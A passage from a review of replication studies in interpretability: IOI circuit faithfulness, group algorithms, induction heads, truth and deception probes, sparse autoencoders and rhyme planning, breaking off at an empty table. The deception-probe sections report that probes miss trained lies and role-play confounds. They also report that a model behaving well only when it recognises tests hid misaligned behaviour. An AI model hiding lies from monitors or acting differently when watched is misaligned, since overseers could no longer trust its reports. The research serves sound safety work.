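The IOI circuit from November 2022 became the most studied circuit in any language model. It was familiar enough that GPT-5 could describe it when Haklay and colleagues asked, although GPT-5 attributed the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. Wang and colleagues, who identified the circuit, had written that their tests pointed to remaining gaps, and in 2024 three studies examined how large those gaps were.

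In July 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders recalculated the circuit's 87% faithfulness score with other reasonable settings in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The published circuit specifies which heads pass information to which others, but Wang and colleagues had tested it by keeping whole heads, including connections that the circuit doesn't list. When Miller and colleagues kept only the listed connections, a more exact test of the hypothesis, the median score rose well above 100%, the full model's level. The score fell when they replaced ablated activations with values from a single other sentence instead of an average over many, and rose when they computed that average over more sentences.

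The circuit's score also depended on whether averaging came before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first is equivalent to dividing the totals, 4 by 4.5, which gives 89%. Calculating the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives a substantially higher score on the real data. Scores for individual sentences also varied widely. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. So although the average was 87%, the circuit was far too weak or far too strong on many sentences.

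Whether a connection belongs in a circuit can depend on how the experimenter removes it. Miller and colleagues tested this on tiny models compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit could be worked out for each method. One of these models reports, at each position, what share of the characters so far are x's. One connection in it carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The model still works if the experimenter replaces that connection's activation with one from another input, but breaks if the experimenter sets it to zero, so the connection counts as part of the circuit only under zeroing. Earlier work had run three discovery algorithms with replacement but graded them against the circuit defined by zeroing, and all three appeared to miss part of it. Once Miller and colleagues used the same method for the algorithms and the reference circuit, and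 adapted two of the algorithms to score connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

The choice of ablation therefore partly determines what an experiment tests. For IOI, zeroing activations tests how the model decides to produce a name and how it chooses which one, while averaging them tests only the choice, with a name assumed to come next. Miller and colleagues found that seven well-known studies each used a different combination of settings, so their scores aren't directly comparable. They also found similar sensitivity in two other circuits, including one that completes Python docstrings, the comments that describe a function's parameters.

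Also in July 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the sentences on which a circuit does worst. They tested the IOI and docstring circuits and the greater-than circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They compared the circuit's full set of output probabilities with the model's using KL divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical and has no upper limit. They replaced activations outside the circuit with those from another sentence. In one version, this could be any sentence of the same type. In the other, it had to match the original in details such as the place and the object.

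| Circuit | Any sentence: mean | Any sentence: worst | Matched: mean | Matched: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prefer the first version, on the grounds that the published explanation of IOI gives places and objects no role, so changing them should do no harm. But the mean for IOI falls almost ninefold when they match, which suggests that much of the divergence came from the stray place or object. The matched failures are harder to explain away. When Jacob gives a necklace after having fun with Stephen at the house, the model answers "Stephen" and the circuit confidently answers "Jacob".

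Many of the sentences on which the circuit did worst involved a kiss or a necklace, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggested that components outside the circuit respond to romantic objects. Sorting all the sentences by object supported the pattern, but the dataset has only eight objects, and a basketball appears in four of the ten worst cases of the first version. The failures are well established, but the romantic explanation was a guess that nobody had yet tested by intervention. The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases under the first version, its top answer matched the model's.

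In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (October 2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues applied three strict statistical tests to six published circuits. Equivalence requires the circuit to outperform the full model on about half of the examples (40% to 60%). Independence requires that, once the circuit is removed, the performance of the rest of the model has no statistical relationship to that of the full model. Minimality requires every connection in the circuit to matter more than a randomly added one. Researchers had compiled two of the six circuits into their models.

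| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit can fail the equivalence test and still be a fair approximation of the model. One that kept 87% of the logit difference on every sentence would fail because its logit difference would be smaller than the model's every time. The IOI and greater-than circuits were also more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they are clearly not arbitrary. The minimality failures are more informative. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness. This helps reconcile the two studies of greater-than,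 because a circuit can reproduce the model closely and still contain parts it doesn't need.

Shi and colleagues also tested knockouts that replaced activations with those from another sentence. On the IOI and greater-than tasks, knocking out the circuit alone did more damage than knocking out the entire model. The pattern disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros instead. A large drop in performance after a knockout is therefore weak evidence by itself that a circuit is correct.

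These studies agree, but they are less independent than they look. Garriga-Alonso is an author of two of them and advised on the third. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso took their sentences from an earlier project on automated circuit discovery, which Garriga-Alonso also co-authored, and Shi and colleagues took their experimental configuration from it. Shared code makes results easier to compare, but any mistake in it would affect both studies.

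Together, the studies narrow the claim about IOI. The 26 heads account for much of the model's choice of name on sentences of the original type, and the replication with newly generated sentences found the same. But the circuit doesn't fully explain what the model does on each sentence, and neither its score nor its size can be interpreted without the settings that produced it. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), IOI circuits found by automatic search in a model with standard training needed 512 connections to reach 70% faithfulness, 4,000 to reach 90%, and 16,000 to reach 95%.

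### Two algorithms for one small network

Such disputes should be easier to settle in a network small enough to inspect completely. One popular test case is group composition. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five cards. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and must output ab, the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing b and then a.

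In February 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks combine the elements of a group by using representations. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements, ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On this account, the network turns its inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c is the right answer. Based on the weights, outputs and ablations, Chughtai and colleagues reported that networks consistently learned this algorithm.

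In December 2023 Stander, Yu and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They studied rearrangements of five and six cards and found that the networks relied on subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the full one, and on cosets, which are shifted copies of a subgroup. For five cards, one coset contains the 24 rearrangements that move the first card to position 3. If b moves the first card to position 3, and a moves whatever is in position 3 to position 4, then ab, which applies b first, moves the first card to position 4. A network can compute this from the cosets that a and b belong to, without multiplying matrices, and enough facts of this kind leave only one possible answer for ab.

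Both accounts can fit the same weights because their mathematics overlaps. One representation of a rearrangement is a five-by-five grid of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row 4, column 3 if the card in position 3 moves to position 4. Each entry records membership of a coset, and multiplying two grids chains their moves together, as in the coset argument. The trace score counts the cards that ab and c send to the same place, which is five for the right answer and at most three for any other. So if a network stores coset memberships, a researcher who looks for representations will find them, and the answers will have the scores that the matrix account predicts, even if the network never multiplies matrices.

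In October 2024 Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, found that each account had captured part of the structure, and combined them into a more complete one. As an unusually demanding test, they turned the combined explanation into a mathematical proof of a network's minimum accuracy. For rearrangements of five items, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee on their own. The representations in the first claim do exist, but its description of how the network uses them was incomplete. Establishing this took 20 months, even though the networks had a single hidden layer and the task had an exact mathematical description.

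### The same algorithm with different heads

Chughtai and colleagues also asked whether different networks learn the same circuits, and found mixed evidence. They could describe the whole family of circuits that a network might learn for a group, but which of those circuits it learned, and in what order, seemed arbitrary. Later work on language models found something similar.

The most successful claim of the period concerns induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If the text ends with "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the head attends to the "ley" that followed the first "Durs" and raises the score of "ley" as the next token. Olsson and colleagues found that these heads appear at about the same stage of training, after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens, in models of every size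 they examined.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (July 2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed the Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training and found that induction heads emerged in most of them soon after 2 billion tokens. This is a strict replication because the models and their training were new. The induction circuit also did best among the four naturally learned circuits that Shi and colleagues tested. These results support the claims about what induction heads do and when they form, but they don't test the more ambitious suggestion that the heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

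Tigges and colleagues also looked for the IOI algorithm in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and again found name mover heads directed by S-inhibition heads. To check each step of the algorithm, they measured how much of the relevant effect ran through the proposed heads. This share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. It stayed stable for the rest of training once the circuit had formed.

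The individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model continued to perform the task. Pythia-160M had no duplicate token heads in its circuit, although the larger models did. Copy suppression heads, which lower the scores of names that have already appeared, work against the right answer in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia. The finding therefore holds for the roles heads play rather than for particular heads. Tigges and colleagues studied a single family of models on simple tasks, with only 70 sentences for IOI, and caution that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

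If the parts can change while the algorithm stays the same, two different circuits aren't necessarily evidence of two mechanisms. In June 2026, Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a copying task similar to the one induction heads perform. They ran an automated search on five Pythia models, with common tokens in some runs and rare ones in others, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the other. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a control, Makou and colleagues trained small models to switch between two rules, and the same tests correctly detected two mechanisms.

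They also found that keeping all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components, instead of only the listed ones, raised the circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. For IOI, Miller and colleagues had found that testing whole heads gave lower scores than testing listed connections, so neither method consistently gives higher scores. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found that IOI circuits discovered under different settings were mostly not interchangeable.

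## 2022 to 2026: truth probes and sparse autoencoder features are re-examined

While some researchers studied the circuits a model uses to compute an answer, others studied what its activations represent. People worried about dishonest AI most wanted to know whether the activations indicate that a statement is false even when the model outputs it. If they do, a probe could serve as a lie detector.

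### A truth probe that needs no labels

An ordinary probe learns from labelled examples, so researchers can train it only on questions whose answers they already know. In December 2022, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. CCS relies on the fact that opposite answers to a yes-or-no question cannot both be true. If "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true, then "Are cats mammals? No" is false. Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a language model were likely to behave this way.

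CCS has three steps:

1. Complete each question with "Yes" (x⁺) and with "No" (x⁻), and record the model's activations for both texts.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text, and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. This should remove the difference in the last word and leave the difference in truth.
3. Train a linear probe that gives each text a probability p of being true, choosing its parameters to minimise the average of the following loss over all the questions.

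L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The formula doesn't use the right answer or determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues therefore scored the probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, which makes 50% the lowest possible score.

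Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by placing wrongly answered questions before the real one. For one model, UnifiedQA, this lowered direct accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was the most promising result for lie detection, because CCS stayed accurate while the model's own answers got worse.

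### Other features fit the same formula

The first re-examination, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), came about seven months later. It rebuilt CCS for Meta's LLaMA 30b, using plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes reached a very low loss, between 0.003 and 0.013, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. Most of them had learned to detect negation. At one layer, the average output was 0.990 for sentences without a negation and 0.012 for sentences with one, although only about half of each kind were true. This happened despite the subtraction in step 2, which should have prevented it.

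That result might have been due to the new set-up. LLaMA generates text from left to right, and GPT-J, the only model of that type in the original study, had also done comparatively badly, at about 62%. But Levinstein and Herrmann also raised an objection that applies to any model. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, but so do those of "this is true and commonly believed" and "this is false or not commonly believed", so a probe that tracked common belief would satisfy the formula equally well.

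*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, December 2023) proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by learning an arbitrary property instead of truth. The property h can be anything that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. If the probe outputs p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, the first term of the loss is (h − h)² = 0. The second term is also 0, because one of the two outputs is always 0. The loss cannot go any lower, even though the probe has learned only whether the number of letters is even.

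The theorem proves that such probes exist, but training may not find them, and a linear probe may be unable to express some of them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which probes training finds. They used film reviews, which CCS should sort into positive and negative, and randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half. They then trained 50 probes on activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, varying only the starting parameters. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance, and a substantial number of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly assigned opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was clear only when Alice repeated her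 opinion several times.

CCS still scored well with the standard prompts, so the original measurements held up, but Farquhar and colleagues refuted the explanation for them. CCS finds the most prominent difference between the pairs after the effect of the last word is removed, and in the original datasets that difference often corresponded to the right answer. Much simpler methods that find the main direction of variation do nearly as well, which suggests that the logical formula contributed little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the same weakness as an implicit assumption in CCS that the most prominent remaining difference is knowledge.

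Labels alone don't solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann also rebuilt an earlier probe that learned from labelled true and false statements. It was about 82% accurate on scientific facts but only about 40% accurate on negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%. The training labels had matched both "true" and "true and contains no negation", so nothing in them favoured the first.

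### Deception probes and their first results

By 2025 researchers had moved from probing for truth to probing for deception. The probe that later studies tested most often came from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in February 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues explain how it works in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). To train it, researchers instruct a model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then supply the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They discard the last five tokens, so the text might stop at "The blue whale is the". Because the replies are identical, the probe has to learn how the instruction changes the activations. To test a new response, researchers average the probe's score over its tokens.

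The usual measure for such a probe is AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen deceptive response above a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the probe scores honest responses higher more often than not. The first results exceeded 0.96 on tests such as one in which the model conceals insider trading. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary responses, the probe caught at least 96% of the deceptive ones.

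Within months, further tests raised doubts about the probe. In July 2025 Parrack and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the original probe, confirmed that it often flagged innocent fiction and role-play. In November Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest model responses, showed near-chance performance in many settings. Natarajan and colleagues then tested a probe of this design on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model from Google, and found a mean AUROC of 0.689. The probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt told the model to lie, 0.518 on deliberate underperformance, and 0.374 on questions where the model knew the answer but was under pressure to lie about it.

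To find out why, they trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, training facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the layer only 2.7%. In a repeat on Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, the instructions explained 71.0%. A result from one probe with one pair of instructions could therefore change a great deal under other reasonable wordings.

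Natarajan and colleagues concluded that no single probe would be enough, and that an organisation should choose instructions to match the kind of deception it wants to detect. The evidence for this is suggestive. When they picked the best of their specialised probes for each dataset, the mean rose to 0.797, but they picked after seeing the scores, which inflates the result, and they present the figure as a ceiling. A single probe chosen beforehand on separate examples reached 0.721. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations do differ between honest and deceptive responses, but the direction of the difference doesn't carry over from one dataset to the next.

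### A threshold error, and models trained to lie

In *Did you lie?* (June 2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt the Apollo probe at the UK's AI Security Institute. They could reproduce its published performance only by copying what looked like a mistake in the released code. The Apollo paper described averaging the score over each response and setting the threshold so that 1% of ordinary responses exceeded it. The code instead set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled from all the responses. When they set the threshold as the paper described, detection on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

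Rerunning the original code would have returned 96% again, so the difference showed up only in a re-implementation from the written description. The correction narrows the claim about how much deception the probe would catch in use, but it does not change the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold.

Cooney and colleagues then tested the probe more broadly. It did well across 31 models at detecting lies that a prompt had asked for, and it tended to do better on more capable models. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest responses, was 0.77 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.95 for the newer Gemma 4 31B. Some of the weakness that Natarajan and colleagues found may therefore come from the model they used.

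Lies that models learn in training are closer to what safety researchers worry about. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something. One kind of model treats the user as a woman, for instance by choosing feminine forms in a French translation, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. In its written reasoning, the model states the user's gender and its policy of denying that it knows. The table gives median balanced accuracy, where chance is 0.5.

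| Detector | Lies on request | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

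They also checked whether training was the cause. They gave a model without that training a prompt describing the gender secret, so that it told the same lie on request. The Apollo probe scored 0.5 there too, so it fails on this sort of lie however the lie arises. Their own "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, so the training probably did cause its drop. Without this control, the table would suggest the same explanation for both probes' results.

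The Apollo probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, meaning it scored a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time. However, the threshold set using ordinary text was wrong for these answers. Cooney and colleagues think such a signal could help an auditor who has other evidence, but they also think no current detector can justify a confident claim about what a model believes.

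### When the answer key is wrong

Re-examining a lie detector requires examples of lies, which are hard to obtain. A model is usually said to lie when it states something it believes to be false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to represent the sky as green, or might have learned to say so by reflex. In either case, a probe would be right not to flag the statement, but the test would score it as wrong.

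Cooney and colleagues found signs that this had happened. An earlier model, trained to treat the user as female while denying it, assumed a male user 23% of the time in new situations. Part of Liars' Bench counts wrong answers to hazardous questions as lies, and Cooney and colleagues' automated check disagreed with 34% of the lying labels there. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model review their own labels, and about a quarter changed. Some of the apparent failures of deception probes, and some of the apparent successes, may therefore be due to flaws in the tests.

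Hopkins and colleagues trained whole language models to answer whether they had lied, but even with better labels, these detectors generalized poorly to new kinds of lie. Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie it included, but on new kinds AUROC stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely above the same model's score without the training. Detectors trained on one kind of claimed inability worked on another but not on factual lies, which suggests that they had learned features specific to each kind of lie.

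### Role-play and obedience

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight earlier probes on role-play. Three models answered factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard, which gave 8,916 answers after human review. At first, most of the probes separated true from false answers well. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt and scored them again.

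They also devised tests in which the true answer lacks some other property that the false answer has. In the test for obedience, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The candidate answer "(13)" is right but disobeys the instruction, while "[11]" is wrong but obeys it. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Obedience test |
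|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

From the first column alone, all the probes appear to work. The second shows that two of them depended largely on the prompt. In the third, every earlier probe in the table ranks a wrong answer that follows instructions above a correct answer that doesn't, and one does so almost every time. This is probably because models learn in training both to be truthful and to follow instructions, so the two go together in most data.

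Obedience can't be the whole explanation, though. The probe with the worst score on that test, 0.032, scored 0.901 under the shared character prompt, where the true answer is also the disobedient one. Conversely, the "did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 scored almost perfectly on all three tests of this type but only 0.171 under the character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that there are further confounders to find.

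Von Klinski and colleagues' verdict also depends on counting an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it suits the character. Someone who thinks a model playing a flat-earther is sincere within the role would expect a working probe to follow the role, and would not call 0.328 a failure. The researchers chose their definition for safety reasons, since the user reads the same falsehood either way.

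The new probe was trained on simple facts, including cases where the prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer. These cases separate truth from obedience in the training data, so the perfect score on the obedience test is expected. The score of 0.976 is more impressive because the characters were not in the training data. But the team that designed the probe also designed the tests, and the result is three months old, an age at which the earlier probes also looked good.

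Even a perfect truth probe might miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

### Sparse autoencoders under test

Researchers train a probe to detect a property they have named in advance. They hoped sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would list a model's features without anyone naming them first, and break any activation down into the concepts the model itself uses. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, and separately Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic in *Towards Monosemanticity*, reported that SAE features in small language models were easier to interpret than single neurons. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues extended the method to the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet.

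Three studies in early 2025 examined parts of that claim. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on networks with random parameters, much as Adebayo and colleagues had done for saliency maps, and obtained features with interpretability scores similar to those from trained networks. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds, and the resulting dictionaries overlapped only partly. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes built on SAE features had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes.

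The results from random networks show that a readable feature is poor evidence that the model learned the concept, but not that features from a trained model are meaningless. They matter most where the evidence is an AI-written label. The results from different seeds undermine the idea of one true list of features, because a feature that appears in one dictionary but not another may be a product of the SAE's training. A feature could still be useful under either result, so the comparison with ordinary probes was important.

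In that comparison, classifiers built from SAE features mostly did not hold up better on new kinds of data, though Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had expected them to. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in December 2025, explains that a classifier using a few interpretable features was expected to depend less on accidents of its training data. Results were similarly poor on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. SAEs also leave part of each activation unexplained, and the team saw no sign that this error was going away. It cut back its SAE research as a result.

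The team also makes a case for SAEs, which have revealed things nobody had thought to look for, including features that mark whether a model knows facts about a person or place. SAEs have also helped researchers extract a goal that others had hidden in a model. The team recommends using them to explore, then building a labelled dataset once there is something definite to study. This claim is much narrower than the one made in 2023, and it fits the "cryptographic keys" case, where an SAE pointed to a real failure but not to its cause.

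### Judging a method by what it can do

For much of 2024, the DeepMind team measured progress on SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. Those scores improved, but nobody could say what a given error implied about understanding the model. Because of this experience, the team now recommends proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a goal concerning future ones. Success on a good proxy task would be a reason to think researchers were closer to the real goal.

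Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% in Anthropic's tests before release. The model had also become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts, one of which brought out the awareness of being tested, and subtracted that direction while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. Researchers had worked on SAEs for years, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions, but SAEs did no better than this single pair of prompts, which a reconstruction score could not have shown.

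Proxy tasks can also test understanding. One team can hide a goal in a model and ask another to find it, or a researcher can predict an intervention's effect and then try it. Such tasks can show that the researcher is wrong, usually within the length of a project. Replication takes longer, and it can confirm a finding that is of no use to anyone. For example, independent teams could closely agree on an SAE's reconstruction error without learning whether SAEs help with anything.

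A method can succeed at a proxy task for the wrong reason. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now", and it advises researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own results. It also concedes that the hard part in the Sonnet case is showing that the behaviour changed because the model was less aware of the test, and not because of a side effect of the intervention. Success at editing facts had misled researchers in a similar way.

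The Apollo probe did well on its developers' own proxy tasks, which covered realistic deception as well as simple lies, but it had two problems that could not be seen in the scores. The threshold in the code differed from the one in the paper, which Cooney and colleagues found by rebuilding the probe 16 months after its publication. The probe had also learned something other than dishonesty from the contrast between honest and dishonest instructions, as von Klinski and colleagues demonstrated under a shared character prompt three months later.

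## 2025 and 2026: rhyme planning and circuit discovery under outside tests

Anyone can download GPT-2 small or Pythia and check claims about them. But in 2025, some of the most discussed interpretability results came from a company studying its own commercial model, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. Other researchers could only look for the same mechanism in different models. If they didn't find it, the models might differ, the tools might have missed it, or the original claim might be wrong.

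### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, plans rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model had candidate endings ready before it wrote the first word of the second line. A model that writes one token at a time could also produce such a line without planning, by looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word.

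Lindsey and colleagues' main tool was a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It reads the input to each feed-forward layer and uses a few active features to predict the outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features and whose arrows show how strongly one feature raises another or raises the output. The graph holds the model's attention patterns fixed and includes extra nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Because the graph describes a substitute for the model, they treated each one as a hypothesis and tested it by intervening in Claude itself.

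In the graph for "rabbit", features for the rhyming sound activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, the token that separates the two lines of the couplet. Lindsey and colleagues tested this with steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model runs. At one token after another, they subtracted the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem. The last word changed only when they steered at the newline. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words before it. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

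Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They offered their cases only as proof that such mechanisms exist in one model, so results from other models can show how far the finding generalises but can't refute it.

### Open models fetch the rhyme late

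In 2026, three studies looked for rhyme planning in open models. Two share an author with the Anthropic report, Callum McDougall in one case and Emmanuel Ameisen in the other, so only the third is fully independent.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in *What's the plan?* (January 2026), ten months after the original. They did not use a transcoder. To steer from lines rhyming with "sick" to lines rhyming with "pain", they averaged the activations at the end of 85 lines of each kind, took the difference, multiplied it by 1.5 and added it at the same place in a new line. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme of the second line in every model. Adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

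Maar and colleagues also tested whether the earlier words in the second line lead up to its rhyme. They removed the first line and the second line's final word, then had the model fill in that word again. For example, a line that runs "bathed in a golden" will probably end in "light" even if the model hasn't seen the line before it. Every model produced a word in the right rhyme family more often than chance, and about as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones. The earlier words therefore make the rhyme more likely, but the test doesn't show how early in the line this starts.

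Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. They count a model as planning only if it represents a future word and that representation causes it both to produce the word (forward planning) and to write earlier text that fits it (backward planning). For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" only because "accountant" follows it. In the Qwen3 family, the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Features for the planned word were active before the article, and removing them made "an" less likely.

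Couplets gave a weaker result. When Hanna and Ameisen swapped the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, the largest model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with its normal rhyming rate of about 60%, which shows forward planning. But the words it wrote before the new rhyme made that rhyme no easier to reach than the original line did, so they found no strong backward planning. A possible reason, based on their circuit, is that the model starts the second line with little planning. Features that signal the approaching end of the line then make it attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound. They did find some features for a specific upcoming word, mostly in set phrases such as "in the night".

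The two studies are compatible if these models prepare for a rhyme over the last few words of the line. Neither study found good evidence that they choose the rhyming word before the line begins, as Claude appeared to do.

### Three claims and seven pairs

The independent test came in September 2026. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, divided the steering result into three claims:

- Position: steering works at a single position and does nothing elsewhere.
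- Site: that position is the newline before the line.
- Plan: features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The position claim alone doesn't rule out improvisation, because steering just before the last word could force out a different word, so the evidence for planning depends on the other two claims.

Jacopin used one consumer graphics card, four small open models, and transcoders released by others. No software existed for drawing attribution graphs with these transcoders on such a machine, so Jacopin chose features by the words they promote. This method finds features that help output a rhyming word but may miss those that help plan it. Each test poem stopped just before its last word. Jacopin subtracted the features for the poem's own rhyme, added one for another word, and tried this at every position at eight strengths. The table shows the probability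 of the other word before steering and at the best setting.

| Model | Transcoder | Poem's rhyme | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
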